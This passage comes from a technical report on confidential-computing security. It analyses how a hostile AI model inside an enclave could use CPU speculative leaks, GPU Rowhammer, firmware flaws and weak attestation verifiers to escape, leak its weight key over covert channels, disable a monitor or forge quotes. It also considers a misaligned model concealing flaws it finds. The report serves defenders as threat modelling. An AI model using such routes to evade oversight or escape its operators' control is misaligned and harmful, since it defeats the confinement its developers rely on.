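A guest can do this alone, or it can work with the host to gain a second way to read the traces. The review's two other speculative leaks require control of the host. Swidowski and colleagues warn that a usable flaw of this type could expose everything the module has mapped at the time, including guests' private memory. The attestation key is in the separate quoting enclave, so the flaw doesn't directly allow anyone to forge quotes.

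Intel (2026) scores the flaw at 4.1 out of 10 on one version of the industry's severity scale and 5.6 on a newer version, both of which count as medium. Intel rates the possible loss of confidentiality as high, but the score is lower because the attack is complex and needs a privileged user. A language model would need to control its virtual machine's kernel to carry out the attack, because ordinary programs can't issue the necessary requests. A model that can run commands might gain that control through a flaw in the virtual machine's operating system.

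The flaw affects servers with fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon or Xeon 6 processors that run older versions of the module. The fix adds an instruction that makes the processor finish the check before continuing. Intel supplied it between September and December 2025, and planned to start a TCB recovery after the public disclosure on 10 February 2026. Until that recovery, a verifier that relied on Intel's overall verdict would presumably have kept accepting unpatched machines. Google found no sign that anyone had exploited the review's findings against its customers. Swidowski and colleagues give no leak rate for this flaw, so it's hard to say how practical the attack would have been.

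More flaws like this one are likely because processors have no hardware remedy for this class of leak. Developers instead look for dangerous places in the code and insert a protective instruction at each one, which slows the code somewhat. For several weak spots that the reviewers couldn't exploit, Intel planned to weigh the risk against the slowdown case by case. Seven years after researchers described the problem, the module's safety therefore still depends on how thoroughly developers have searched for weak spots.

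### The attestation keys that leaked

Foreshadow, published in 2018, used a leak of this kind to extract the attestation key from Intel's own quoting enclave. Speculative execution exposed enclave memory while it was in the processor's innermost cache. With the extracted key, an attacker could forge quotes.

Intel changed the processor's microcode to clear the cache when an enclave exits, and carried out a TCB recovery with new attestation keys. In 2020 another group published SGAxe, which used a different leak to extract attestation keys from machines that had Intel's earlier patches. Intel patched the processors and renewed the keys again.

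Both attacks ran as software on the host, and SGX was built to withstand attacks from there. A model inside a confidential virtual machine is in a weaker position, because it would have to leak memory from an enclave that it doesn't manage. The attacks still matter for the running example because TDX relies on an SGX enclave to sign its quotes, so any new leak from SGX on the same processor could put TDX quotes in doubt too.

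### From a guest into the host

*Speculative Dereferencing of Registers* (2020) demonstrated a complete attack from a virtual machine running under KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux. The attack used the Foreshadow weakness to read host memory. It worked even with the recommended Foreshadow mitigations on, provided that a separate and seemingly unrelated set of Spectre mitigations was off. Microsoft's Hyper-V, which has its own Foreshadow mitigation, did not show the same weakness, although the researchers had expected it to.

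*VMScape* (Graf, Rüegge and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on QEMU, an ordinary program on the host that provides a guest's virtual disks and other devices. Existing defences protected the hypervisor's kernel from a malicious guest but left QEMU exposed. The researchers, quoted by Openwall (2025), explain that the branch predictor on every generation of AMD's Zen processors doesn't distinguish the host's code from the guest's. A guest can therefore influence the processor's predictions when QEMU runs.

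According to the abstract reproduced in Semiconductor Engineering (2025), the attack read QEMU's memory at 32 bytes per second on an AMD Zen 4 machine and exposed disk encryption keys. The attacker needed only to control a guest, and QEMU was unmodified. SC Media reports that the leaked data was 98.7% accurate, that 43% of attempts succeeded, and that the whole attack took less than 13 minutes, including 128 seconds to read out the key. At 32 bytes per second, an attacker can read about 4,000 bytes in 128 seconds, which is more than a hundred times the size of the key.

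The weakness affects AMD's Zen 1 to Zen 5 processors and Intel's older Coffee Lake chips. Zen 4 and Zen 5 are current server designs that support SEV-SNP, while Coffee Lake predates TDX. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-40300* describes the Linux fix, which clears the predictor after a guest stops running and before a program such as QEMU resumes. Workloads that often switch between the two slow down the most. Linux Adictos' *VMScape Spectre-BTI* reports a typical slowdown of about 1%. Intel's *VMSCAPE* (2025) says that existing mitigations on its processors can address the problem.

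VMScape would not break attestation, because Graf and colleagues attacked from an ordinary virtual machine and QEMU isn't part of an enclave's TCB. But it weakens the host's ability to confine a dangerous model. An operator who blocks the model's network access also needs to keep the host's secrets from it. If the model can read disk keys or administrators' credentials from host memory, it gains a foothold outside the enclave even though every attestation quote remains true.

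### How much a slow leak can carry

A leak of 32 bytes per second can expose a key quickly, even though it is slow relative to the size of a model's weights. Even at one bit per second, a 256-bit key would leak in 256 seconds, or a little over four minutes, while a terabyte of weights (8 × 10¹² bits) would take about 250,000 years.

Leaking the key that decrypts the weights is often as damaging as leaking the weights themselves. If the cloud company copies the encrypted weight files, a covert channel has to deliver only the 256-bit key for the company to have the whole model. Leaking an attestation key may be even more damaging, since its holder can forge attestations to make the key server release other secrets.

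Real channels make mistakes. Suppose that the workload sends a stream of ones and zeros, for instance by making the cache busy or leaving it idle, and that each symbol arrives wrong with probability *p*, independently of the rest. The most information that a symbol can then carry, on average, is

*C* = 1 − H(*p*), where H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

This *C* is the channel's capacity per symbol, and H is uncertainty in bits, not the hash function from earlier. *C* is 1 if every symbol is right and 0 if half are wrong at random, because the receiver then can't do better than guessing. An error-correcting code lets the sender make the message as reliable as it likes at any rate below capacity. The table assumes one symbol per second and a sender that gets close to capacity.

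| Chance that a symbol arrives wrong | Capacity per symbol, in bits | Time for a 256-bit key | Time for a terabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 4 minutes | 250,000 years |
| 10% | 0.53 | 8 minutes | 480,000 years |
| 25% | 0.19 | 23 minutes | 1.3 million years |
| 40% | 0.029 | 2.4 hours | 8.7 million years |
| 49% | 0.00029 | 10 days | 880 million years |

Noise is a weak defence for a key. Even when it corrupts a quarter of the symbols, the key leaks in under half an hour. Delaying the leak for days takes enough noise to make the channel almost useless, and adding that much to a cache or a clock would probably slow down legitimate programs too.

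The same formula applies to VMScape. If 98.7% accuracy means that 1.3% of the bits are wrong, each bit read carries about 0.90 bits of information, so reading 256 bits per second yields about 230 bits of information per second. Noise hardly slowed the attack, and most of its 13 minutes went to finding the right place to read.

A limit on the number of symbols per second is easier to reason about, because halving the rate doubles the time a leak takes. A defender can combine such a limit with short-lived keys. At a hundredth of a bit per second, an attacker learns 36 bits in an hour. If the enclave erases a 256-bit key after that hour, the attacker is still missing 220 bits, which is too many to guess.

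This works against a side channel, where the attacker has to read the key while the victim still holds it, but not against a covert channel if the workload has already seen the key. A hostile model could keep a copy in its own memory and send it out over the following week. The loader would have to erase the weight key before the model could read it, and the design would have to stop the model from requesting it again.

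Running many copies of a model also makes leaks faster. If 300 copies hold the same 256-bit key and each sends a different part of it at a hundredth of a bit per second, together they send three bits per second and leak the whole key in about 85 seconds. Defenders can measure only the channels that somebody has thought of, so a measured capacity is a lower bound on what a clever sender could achieve.

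### Bit flips in GPU memory

Rowhammer faults occur when a program reads some rows of memory so often that bits flip in neighboring rows. Researchers have known about these faults in ordinary computer memory for over a decade. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) was the first to demonstrate them on a discrete graphics card, an NVIDIA A6000 with GDDR6 memory.

The attacker had no special privileges and ran programs on a GPU that several customers used in turn, with the memory's error correction switched off. The attacker found only eight bits it could flip across four banks of memory, but flipping one was enough to make another customer's model useless. The model's weights were 16-bit floating-point numbers, each with a sign, an exponent and a fraction. Changing the exponent's top bit from 0 to 1 multiplies an ordinary weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. In tests on five image-recognition models,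 a single flip of this kind reduced average accuracy from 71% to less than 0.1%, while flips in the fraction had almost no effect.

The researchers recommended error correction, which repaired these single-bit flips. It slowed machine-learning programs on the A6000 by 3% to 10% and used about 6.5% of the memory. They also pointed out that NVIDIA's confidential mode gives each virtual machine at least one whole GPU, which blocks attacks on other customers because no two customers share a GPU.

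A hostile model may share a virtual machine with a second model that the developer runs to monitor it. If both use the same GPU and the hostile model can run its own GPU programs, giving the customer a whole GPU doesn't separate the two models. One well-placed bit flip might then disable the monitor while it still appears to be running. No one has demonstrated this, and it would need a GPU with vulnerable memory.

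Later attacks went after the GPU's page tables, which record the physical memory that each program's addresses refer to. A flip in a page table can give a program access to memory that belongs to someone else, and eventually to the host's main memory. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, compare their own attack with the four before it. The counts come from the A6000 with error correction off:

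| Attack | Flips per gigabyte | What the attackers achieved |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | Ruined a neighbour's model |
| GeForge | 18 | Control of the host, with the IOMMU off |
| GPUBreach | 45 | Control of the host, with the IOMMU on |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | Control of the host, with the IOMMU off |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | Control of the host, even with error correction on |

The IOMMU is hardware that limits which parts of main memory a device can reach. On another card, the A5000, GPUThor produced about 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte, compared with 550,000 for the best-known attack on ordinary computer memory. The extra flips also make the attack faster. Taking over a machine with an A6000 took about a minute with GPUThor's method, down from almost 22 hours with GPUHammer's, nearly all of which was spent looking for a usable bit.

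NVIDIA had recommended error correction as the main defence, and it stopped the first four attacks. The cards can repair one wrong bit in each 16-byte block and detect two, but three wrong bits can look like one, and the card then changes the block to another wrong value. In tests on four banks of an A6000 with error correction on, GPUThor caused 94 errors that the card detected but couldn't repair, and one that it didn't detect.

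The undetected error was enough to take over the host, even with the IOMMU on. Surprisingly, the card kept running for about ten milliseconds after a detected error before it shut down. That was long enough for the attacker to gain full control if the IOMMU was off, as it often is by default on Ubuntu. Lin and colleagues needed four days of preparation on the protected card and under two minutes for the final stage.

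Error correction still makes the attack harder, because a careless attempt crashes the GPU. On the A6000, this would happen about once an hour, and an administrator should notice. The more careful preparation avoids these crashes. An administrator can also watch the card's count of repaired errors, but the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand, and in the running example the software that reads it would probably run in the confidential virtual machine, where a hostile model might control it.

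None of this has yet been shown to work on the GPUs in the running example. GPUThor worked on four NVIDIA Ampere workstation cards with GDDR6 memory, none of which has a confidential mode. It caused no bit flips on the newer GDDR6 cards tested, or on those with HBM, the stacked memory in data-centre GPUs such as the H100. GPUHammer found none on an A100, which also uses HBM.

The absence of visible flips is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because newer HBM chips correct single errors internally and may hide them. Both papers predict that several flips in one block could still get past this correction. To prevent flips, they suggest memory that counts how often a program opens each row and refreshes the neighbouring rows in time. Stronger error-correcting codes would also help, but they would use more memory and reduce speed by amounts that nobody has yet established for GPUs.

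Confidential mode would also change what an attacker gains from a successful fault. A model that controls the virtual machine can already read everything in it, so it would target the host's memory and the protected state of the GPU's own firmware. GPUHammer leaves attacks on confidential GPUs to future work.

### Whether AI systems can find such flaws

Finding these leaks takes specialist knowledge and a lot of patience, and an AI system might have both. Swidowski and colleagues tested this during their review of TDX. They gave Google's Gemini models the source code behind 97 of the TDX module's interfaces, one at a time, and asked them to find places where the processor might run past a check. The search took five hours and produced about 200 reports.

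Almost half of those were duplicates. Many of the rest were wrong in ways that showed a poor grasp of the threat model, such as warning about memory that the attacker could already read. After three days of sorting, the team had 16 plausible weak spots. Intel had already protected nine of them, which confirms that Gemini could recognise real weaknesses. Two more could be exploited only on hardware that behaved differently from Intel's current processors. The other five were new, and Intel assigned three CVE identifiers to them. The review doesn't link specific identifiers to these five, but it lists exactly three speculative leaks, including CVE-2025-27572.

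About one report in 40 led to a new flaw, a poor rate for a person who has to check each report, but the conventional analysis tools in the same review contributed little. Gemini did worse on ordinary memory errors, where it sometimes overlooked a check on the line just before the supposed mistake. The reviewers expected models to need much help to turn a finding into a working attack on the module.

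In this work, people chose the target, divided the code into pieces the model could handle, and confirmed the results, with Intel's cooperation throughout. It is clear evidence that AI can help people find leaks, but almost no evidence that a model could find and use one by itself to break out of its own enclave. But the work dates from 2025 and used less capable models than today's. Checking the reports was the bottleneck, and a model in a confidential virtual machine already runs on the hardware it would need for some of those checks.

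## Firmware and the software that enforces the boundary

Google's reviewers found leaks in the TDX module, and Intel fixed them by shipping new code, because much of what vendors sell as hardware protection is software. The processor supplies a few mechanisms, such as an encryption engine and a reserved region of memory. Firmware, which is software that comes with a device and runs underneath the operating system, controls how the machine uses them. Vendors can therefore repair machines they sold years ago. But the code that enforces the boundary around an enclave also contains ordinary programming mistakes, and some of them let an attacker get a valid signature on a false quote.

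### Which parts a workload can call

A hostile model starts inside its virtual machine, so the firmware that handles requests from that machine is the most exposed to it. The table covers the Intel and AMD versions of the server in the running example.

| Component | What it does | How a workload could reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Intel's TDX module | Builds and protects confidential virtual machines | Directly, once it controls its virtual machine's kernel |
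| GPU firmware | Starts the GPU and enforces its confidential mode | Directly, through the driver in the virtual machine |
| AMD's security processor | Sets up SEV-SNP and signs quotes | It can ask for a quote, but the hypervisor relays the request; anything more takes control of the host |
| CPU microcode | Defines how the processor carries out some instructions | It can run the instructions; replacing the microcode takes control of the host |
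| Boot firmware (UEFI, often still called the BIOS) | Configures the machine at startup | After taking the host or a management controller |
| Management controller (BMC) | Lets administrators run the server remotely | Over the network, if the operator has left a route open |
| Data processing unit (DPU) | Takes over networking and security work from the host | Over the network, if the operator has left a route open |

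The TDX module handles one set of requests from the hypervisor and another from virtual machines. Of the five vulnerabilities in Google's review, only CVE-2025-27572, the speculative leak described earlier, is in the code that handles requests from virtual machines. An AI system running in a virtual machine can also reach GPU firmware directly. Outsiders know much less about that firmware than about the TDX module, whose source code Intel publishes.

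The other components matter if the model escapes its virtual machine. If it stole administrator credentials through a leak like VMScape, for example, it might soon be making the hypervisor's requests as well as its own.

### Two audits of the TDX module

Cloud companies often move running virtual machines from one server to another, for instance to repair the first server without interrupting the customer. Normally the hypervisor copies the virtual machine's memory. Under TDX the hypervisor must not read that memory, so version 1.5 of the module added a different procedure. A small helper enclave runs on each server, and the two helpers check each other's quotes and exchange encryption keys. The module then encrypts and exports the virtual machine, and the hypervisors transfer the ciphertext. The customer's quote shows whether its virtual machine is allowed to move and which helper the host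 has attached to it.

This is a lot of code to put inside a trusted computing base. Of the 34,862 lines that version 1.5 added, 8,034 only define data fields, processor settings and the tables that migration needs. Two outside teams have audited the code, and the worst problems each team found were in or near migration.

The first audit (Hania, Villard and colleagues, 2024, *Technical Report of Joint Security Review by Microsoft and Intel*) took four months and ended with two weeks on site. The team examined 29 possible lines of attack, confirmed six vulnerabilities and made 15 suggestions for strengthening the module. Three of the six vulnerabilities could let an attacker break TDX's central guarantee, either by falsifying what a quote reports or by taking over the module completely.

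The forgery was possible because the design was circular. A helper enclave can be trusted only if its quote is sound, but when a virtual machine migrated, the record of its measurement moved with it, protected only by the helpers. A host that supplied its own malicious helper could rewrite that record. The module would then report the false measurement and the genuine signer would sign it, so the attacker didn't need to steal the attestation key. Customers who had forbidden migration were no safer, because the attacker could change that setting in the same record.

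This attack required control of the host, but Hania and colleagues also describe a version in which the host is honest. A malicious customer rents the virtual machine and its helper, and has an accomplice on one compromised machine in the cloud company's network. This customer's position is closer to that of a hostile workload, but the workload would still need control of a helper, and a developer would have no reason to give it that control.

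Intel's fix, in version 1.5.05, stops a move from changing the record of which helper is attached, so a forged quote now reveals the malicious helper. Intel also disabled a feature that would have let a host attach a malicious helper to a virtual machine that had already passed attestation.

Google's audit followed in 2025 and took five months. *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies* (Valamehr, 2026), Intel's account of the work, reports five vulnerabilities and another 35 weaknesses, bugs and suggested improvements. One of the five vulnerabilities let a malicious host take over a virtual machine completely after the customer had checked the machine's attestation quote and trusted it with secrets.

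Every TDX virtual machine has a debug setting for testing. When it is on, the host can read and change the machine's memory. The setting appears in the quote so that customers can refuse a machine that has it turned on. The flaw CVE-2025-30513 let a host turn the setting on while importing a virtual machine from elsewhere. The module checked the setting when it arrived, but the host could still change it before the import finished. Swidowski and colleagues built a working demonstration that recovered the key protecting the migrated data. They also describe a simpler variant on a single server, in which the host never completes the move and keeps reading the virtual machine's memory.

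The severity score is 7.9 out of 10. The flaw affects only virtual machines that allow migration. The fix stops a host from using the module's ordinary setup procedure once an import has begun. Until the fix is deployed everywhere, Google advises customers to check the attestation quote to confirm that their virtual machines do not allow migration. A less severe migration flaw let a host and a malicious helper read up to 8 kilobytes of the module's working memory, including values the module uses to defend itself against memory attacks. The other three vulnerabilities were leaks through speculative execution.

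Comparing Microsoft's and Google's finds can't show how many flaws are left, because Intel had fixed Microsoft's finds before Google started, so the two lists couldn't overlap. An estimate needs that overlap. If two teams search the same code independently and find *a* and *b* flaws, with *c* on both lists, the total is roughly *ab*/*c*. Google still found a way to take over a virtual machine in a feature that Microsoft had singled out for attention. Dell's *DSA-2026-351* (2026), a notice to owners of one of its servers, has since listed three further TDX module vulnerabilities from a later Intel update.

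Both audits also excluded two critical pieces of code, Intel's closed-source startup check and the SGX enclave that signs TDX quotes. Hania and colleagues point out that the security of everything they did review depends on the startup check.

### False information for AMD's security processor

AMD's protection relies on a security processor that runs firmware AMD writes and signs. This processor handles the most sensitive work, which keeps that work off the main processor cores. But it still has to read and write the server's ordinary memory, and in 2026 several attacks exploited the route between the security processor and that memory.

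AMD's server chips are made of several smaller pieces of silicon joined by a network that AMD calls Infinity Fabric. Routing rules determine where each memory request goes. The motherboard maker's boot firmware sets some of these rules because it contains the board's wiring details. AMD doesn't sign or trust that firmware. AMD's design relies on the security processor to check the configuration before SEV-SNP starts.

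*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) identifies a gap in that arrangement. The boot firmware couldn't alter the rules for main memory, but it could alter another set, which the chip applied first, contrary to AMD's documentation. As a result, some of the security processor's writes never reached memory, but its firmware continued as if they had. Those writes were meant to set up the table that stops the hypervisor from accessing virtual machines' memory.

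With the table corrupted, an attacker could read and write a victim's memory, switch a running virtual machine into debug mode and forge attestation quotes. The attacker needed control of the hypervisor and the boot firmware but no physical access, and SEV-SNP was designed to withstand an attacker in that position. The researchers also considered Intel's chips but could not feasibly analyze them because Intel's check is proprietary and undocumented. The lack of an equivalent result for Intel is therefore weak evidence that its chips are safe.

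AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) attributes the flaw (CVE-2025-54510) to a missing check in the security processor's firmware. AMD scores it 5.9 out of 10, counting a loss of integrity but not of confidentiality, which is hard to reconcile with an attack that reads a victim's memory. The description mentions only some products based on AMD's newest design, Zen 5, but the list of fixes includes older server families. The new firmware raises the version number in the quote.

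Other attacks on the same route have fewer requirements. *Staleus* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) requires only control of the hypervisor. The chip normally ensures that every component sees the latest version of cached data, but the hypervisor could turn this off for the security processor, which then worked from outdated memory. The attacker could then forge the data behind a quote and turn on debug mode. The attack succeeded every time on the two server processors tested. *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) made the security processor write values the attacker chose.

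In November 2026, The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing* reported Mior, another attack from ETH Zurich. Mior lets an attacker modify a virtual machine's memory and fake the signed report of what the machine is running. Like Fabricked, it requires control of the hypervisor and the BIOS.

A model can't carry out any of these attacks from inside its virtual machine. Fabricked is especially hard for a model because the attacker has to change the boot firmware and then restart the server, which would shut down the model's virtual machine. The model would need an accomplice or a copy of itself running elsewhere. But a model that had a forged attestation quote from a server it controls could ask the key server for the weight key and run a copy of itself outside the developer's control.

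### Microcode that AMD never signed

Microcode is code inside the processor that defines how it carries out some of its instructions. AMD fixes bugs by releasing microcode patches, and the processor should accept only patches that AMD has signed. Researchers at Google found that this check didn't work. *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025) reproduces Google's advisory on the flaw, CVE-2024-56161.

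A signature normally covers a hash of the patch rather than the patch itself. That is safe only if nobody can construct a second patch with the same hash. For the hash, AMD had used a function designed to let two parties who share a secret key detect tampering. Someone who knows that key can construct two inputs with the same output. Every processor that checks the signature must contain the key, and AMD had reused one key across several generations, so learning it from a single chip was enough to defeat the check on every chip that shared it.

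Google's team showed that it could write arbitrary patches for AMD's Zen 1 to Zen 4 processors. To install one, an attacker needs administrator access on the host, outside any virtual machine. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026), which also covers a related vulnerability, lists Zen 5 as affected too. For its public demonstration, Google's team made the processor's random-number instruction always return 4, but marked the result as invalid so that correctly written software would ignore it.

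Google's advisory says the flaw could compromise virtual machines protected by SEV-SNP, but it doesn't claim that an attacker could forge quotes. An attacker may not need to forge them, because malicious microcode can change what the processor does when it runs a virtual machine's code, and the measurement would still be correct.

AMD replaced the weak function with a secure hash. Solar Designer explains in a follow-up that AMD also updated the security processor so that the new check is in place before the main cores can load a tampered patch. Otherwise, an attacker could have loaded malicious microcode before the new check took effect.

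### Controllers beside the processor

A data-centre server contains other computers besides its main processor. The management controller lets administrators restart the machine, open its console and update its firmware remotely, whether or not the main operating system is working. A data processing unit handles networking and encryption for the main processor. Neither is supposed to have access to a confidential virtual machine's private memory. But an attacker can use either one to take control of the host, and attacks such as Fabricked begin with that control.

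In October 2026, Scripps News carried a CNN story about a demonstration by Eclypsium, a company that sells firmware security. Its researchers tampered with a model's weights in the memory of an NVIDIA system. One altered model gave a much higher estimate of the chance that China would invade Taiwan. Another told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to the hospital. The attack took less than a minute, and the user saw no sign of it.

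The attacker generally had to be on a network with access to a management controller or a data processing unit, and certain security settings had to be off. The attack then used direct memory access, in which a device reads and writes the server's memory without going through the processor. NVIDIA said the scenarios contained nothing the industry didn't already know, and that strong memory protections block the attack. Eclypsium replied that those protections work only if operators configure them properly. Two outside experts who reviewed the work for CNN found it credible, though one called it fundamentally the same as earlier attacks of this type.

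Eclypsium has a commercial interest in this subject, but other sources provide supporting evidence. Lyakhov's *Bootkit in front of a bootkit* describes an earlier Eclypsium demonstration that bypassed the startup protections of NVIDIA's BlueField-3 data processing unit and used the unit to attack the host's memory. Without the source code, NVIDIA's security researchers found 18 vulnerabilities in a widely used management controller's firmware and built nine working exploits.

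The demonstration shows a weakness in checking weights only once. If the loader hashes the weights when it loads them and someone alters them in memory afterwards, the signed hash will no longer match the running model. Like the GPU bit flips described earlier, this could disable a monitor that runs outside an enclave. The demonstration doesn't show that an enclave would fail, since an enclave's memory protections should stop a device from rewriting weights stored inside it.

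How easily an attacker could reach these controllers depends on the operator. Network World's *Out of band, out of mind* covers a talk by HD Moore, co-founder of the network security company runZero, who disclosed 123 vulnerabilities in management controllers across eight vendors. Some let an attacker run code on the server itself without a password. An attacker could already get into about 12% of the controllers on internal networks without cracking a password, and the new vulnerabilities raised that share to about one in three. These figures come from the networks of runZero's customers, so AI data centres may be more or less secure.

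An attacker can also use a management controller to reach more valuable targets. Eclypsium says that an attacker who exploited one authentication flaw in a management controller could modify the server's boot firmware, which is half of what Fabricked requires. Mondoo's *CVE-2025-23337* describes a flaw that might let an administrator on the server's management controller gain administrator access to a separate controller for NVIDIA's GPUs. An operator who lets a model use the internet should therefore make sure the model has no route to the management network.

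### What an AI attacker would add

People found almost all of these flaws, and the work took a lot of time. Schlüter and colleagues describe debugging boot firmware without a hardware debugger as extremely slow and error-prone. In some experiments, they read their results from a two-digit display on the motherboard. If AI systems can do such work cheaply, many more attackers could find flaws like these, and so could a model acting for itself.

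Google's review of TDX gives a partial measure. According to Valamehr, the team used Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, a Google tool for searching and summarising documents. Gemini found the five new speculative weak spots in the module's code described in the previous section. The debug-setting flaw was different because it came from the way two of the module's interfaces affected each other. Gemini searched for leaks one interface at a time, so it would probably have missed this kind of flaw even if it had been looking for one.

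Intel and Google give the AI more credit in their statements. In Valamehr's article, an Intel fellow says the review showed that AI can do security assurance "at scale", and a Google engineer says tools like Gemini helped find flaws in migration. Both companies have reason to present the project favourably, and people still had to set up Gemini's search and check its answers.

Exploiting a flaw from inside an enclave is harder than finding it in source code. Google's team had documentation, help from Intel's engineers, a test server and its own toolkit for trying out requests. A model in its virtual machine can't attach a debugger to the TDX module or see why an attempt failed. A wrong guess may also crash the virtual machine, which the operator would notice.

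The model may still have read the TDX module's source code, which is public. Hania's team released Cornelius, an emulator that runs the module on an ordinary Windows computer without any TDX hardware. Researchers can save the emulated machine's state, try something, and then restore it. A model with a general-purpose coding environment could do the same, away from the server it meant to attack. In the earlier calculation about persistence, this rehearsal raises the chance that each real attempt succeeds while giving the defender no failures to detect. It would probably help more with logical mistakes, such as the debug-setting flaw, than with speculative leaks, which depend on the physical processor's timing.

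A hostile workload can also use attestation for reconnaissance, by requesting a report on its own server and learning from the version numbers which fixes are missing. It could then wait, and attack only if it was running on a machine with a flaw it already knew how to exploit.

Closed firmware is harder to study, but NVIDIA's work on management controllers and the Fabricked research both show that skilled people can analyse it without source code. For now, combining flaws is likely to be the harder part for a model. To forge an AMD quote with Staleus, it would have to take over its own virtual machine's kernel or find another way out, reach the hypervisor, gain full control there and then carry out the attack. If it had a 30% chance at each of four independent steps, it would succeed less than 1% of the time (0.3⁴ = 0.0081). Better models have a higher chance at every step. At 60% per step,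 a model would succeed about 13% of the time, which is sixteen times as often.

### Whether defenders can patch first

One reply is that chip makers can use the same models, have the source code and laboratories, and see every new product first. This argument is strong for code that hasn't shipped. Intel can search a new TDX module before anyone else has a copy, and it says it is reviewing how to add the techniques from Google's audit to its own testing.

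Finding a flaw in code that is already running on servers only starts the repair. For the microcode flaw, AMD had to prepare new microcode and, for some platforms, new firmware for the security processor. Server makers then had to build these into BIOS updates, and operators had to install the updates and restart their machines. Until then, a machine's quote could not show that it had the fix. Ubuntu notes that operating-system updates can't fully resolve the problem. *Security Center*, the server maker MiTAC Computing's list of security notices, dates its notice about the flaw to 10 June 2025, almost six months after AMD had supplied the fix, though this date may be that of a revision.

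The known dates for four sets of flaws show how long the earlier stages take:

| Flaw | Vendor learned of it | Vendor supplied a fix | Public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD microcode signatures | 25 September 2024 | 17 December 2024 | 3 February 2025 |
| Google's five TDX vulnerabilities | During the 2025 review | September to December 2025 | 10 February 2026 |
| Fabricked | August 2025 | 26 November to 15 December 2025, for servers | 14 April 2026 |
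| Mior | Not public | Security-processor firmware in August 2026; firmware for server makers planned for December | November 2026 |

AMD needed 83 days to fix the microcode flaw, and the public learned of it 48 days after that. An attacker who discovered it on the same day as Google would have had nearly three months when no server could have been safe, and more than four months before most customers knew to demand a newer version. Fabricked took about eight months from report to disclosure. The Mior attack became public before the date on which AMD planned to give server makers the full firmware update, which is worse for customers.

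These delays give operators time to patch. If Intel started a TCB recovery as soon as it had a fix, verifiers that followed Intel's verdict would downgrade every machine whose operator hadn't yet received the fix. Vendors also keep flaws secret so that attackers can't use them before operators have patched, but that secrecy can fail. Solar Designer recounts that ASUS, a motherboard maker, mentioned the microcode fix on a public download page about two weeks before the planned disclosure. ASUS removed the mention within a day or so, but people were already discussing how to extract the patches. A skilled reader can work out from a patch what was wrong with the old code, and AI systems could make this much faster.

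Servers often have more than one known vulnerability awaiting a fix. AMD learned of Fabricked in August 2025 and of Staleus in September, and released its first server firmware against Fabricked in late November. Between September and that release, a verifier couldn't use a valid quote from an affected Zen 5 server to rule out either attack.

A simple model shows how these periods add up. Suppose that researchers report serious flaws at random, at an average rate of *λ* per year, and that each stays open for *W* years before verifiers refuse unpatched machines. The average number open at any moment is *λW*, and the chance that at least one is open is

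1 − e^(−*λW*)

| Serious flaws reported per year | Each open for 1 month | Each open for 4 months | Each open for 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15% | 49% | 74% |
| 6 | 39% | 86% | 98% |

Six reported flaws a year is a plausible assumption for AMD. Fabricked, Staleus, BREAKFAST and Mior all became public in 2026, as did Skyfall, which The Hacker News reports alongside Mior, and StackWarp, which lets a malicious host run its own code inside a confidential virtual machine. One university group was behind most of them, so they weren't independent discoveries, and a given server may not be vulnerable to all six. The model also counts only reported flaws, so it understates the real exposure if attackers have kept others secret.

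Defenders who use AI to search existing code will raise *λ* at first. The search is still worth doing, because an attacker can't keep using a reported flaw indefinitely. But if *W* stays at several months, faster discovery also lengthens the list of known flaws that servers still have. Defenders gain the advantage only if repair and deployment speed up too. TDX 1.5 may help, because it lets an operator pause the virtual machines, replace the TDX module and resume them without a restart. This can't do much for flaws in boot firmware or microcode that need a new BIOS.

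The reply also assumes that the defender's model reports every flaw it finds. If the chip maker searches with the same model that a developer later places in the enclave, and that model is misaligned, the model could leave out a flaw it intends to exploit. Searching with several unrelated models, people and conventional tools would make the flaw harder to hide.

Defenders have an advantage against an attacker who is still inside the enclave. The model can directly reach only the TDX module's guest requests, the GPU's firmware and whatever the hypervisor offers to virtual machines, so a vendor could concentrate its search for vulnerabilities and its fastest updates there. An operator can further reduce what the model can reach by attaching fewer virtual devices and keeping the model's tools away from the kernel. The developer can also turn migration off, but an operator who can't move a virtual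 machine has to stop it to install a BIOS update.

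## The verifier and the code it is told to accept

A firmware fix protects a relying party only if the verifier rejects machines that lack it. The chip's signature has no effect until software checks it, and a verifier that skips a step can accept a genuine quote that it should reject.

| Check | What gets through if the verifier skips it |
|---|---|
| Certificate chain | A quote that anybody signed with a key of their own |
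| Revocation | Quotes forged with an attestation key that the chip maker has already withdrawn |
| Version numbers | Genuine machines with flaws that attackers know about |
| Freshness | An old quote that an attacker saved |
| Measurement against reference value | A genuine enclave running any code at all |
| Binding to the connection | A true quote from one machine, presented by another |

Developers of real verifiers have made several of these mistakes. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes the security firm's audit of Meta's system for running AI models on WhatsApp messages. The models run in enclaves on AMD processors and NVIDIA GPUs, and the user's phone acts as the verifier. The auditors found 28 problems before launch, including eight of high severity.

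One flaw was in how the phone checked the firmware's version. It compared the patch level with a minimum, but took that level from the attestation report, which the firmware itself fills in. An attacker who had compromised an old version could therefore claim to be running a new one. Meta switched to checking the patch level in the AMD-signed certificate for the chip's attestation key, where compromised firmware can't change it.

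The report also contained no timestamp or random value from the phone, so an attacker who broke into one enclave once could save its report and connection keys, then run a fake server anywhere that phones would trust indefinitely. Meta now includes a random number from the phone's opening message in every report. Vulners' *Keylime has a hardcoded attestation challenge nonce that allows replay attacks* describes a similar flaw in Keylime, an open-source attestation system whose challenge was a fixed value in the code. An attacker needed administrator access to the monitored machine, which a model would have after taking over its virtual machine's operating system.

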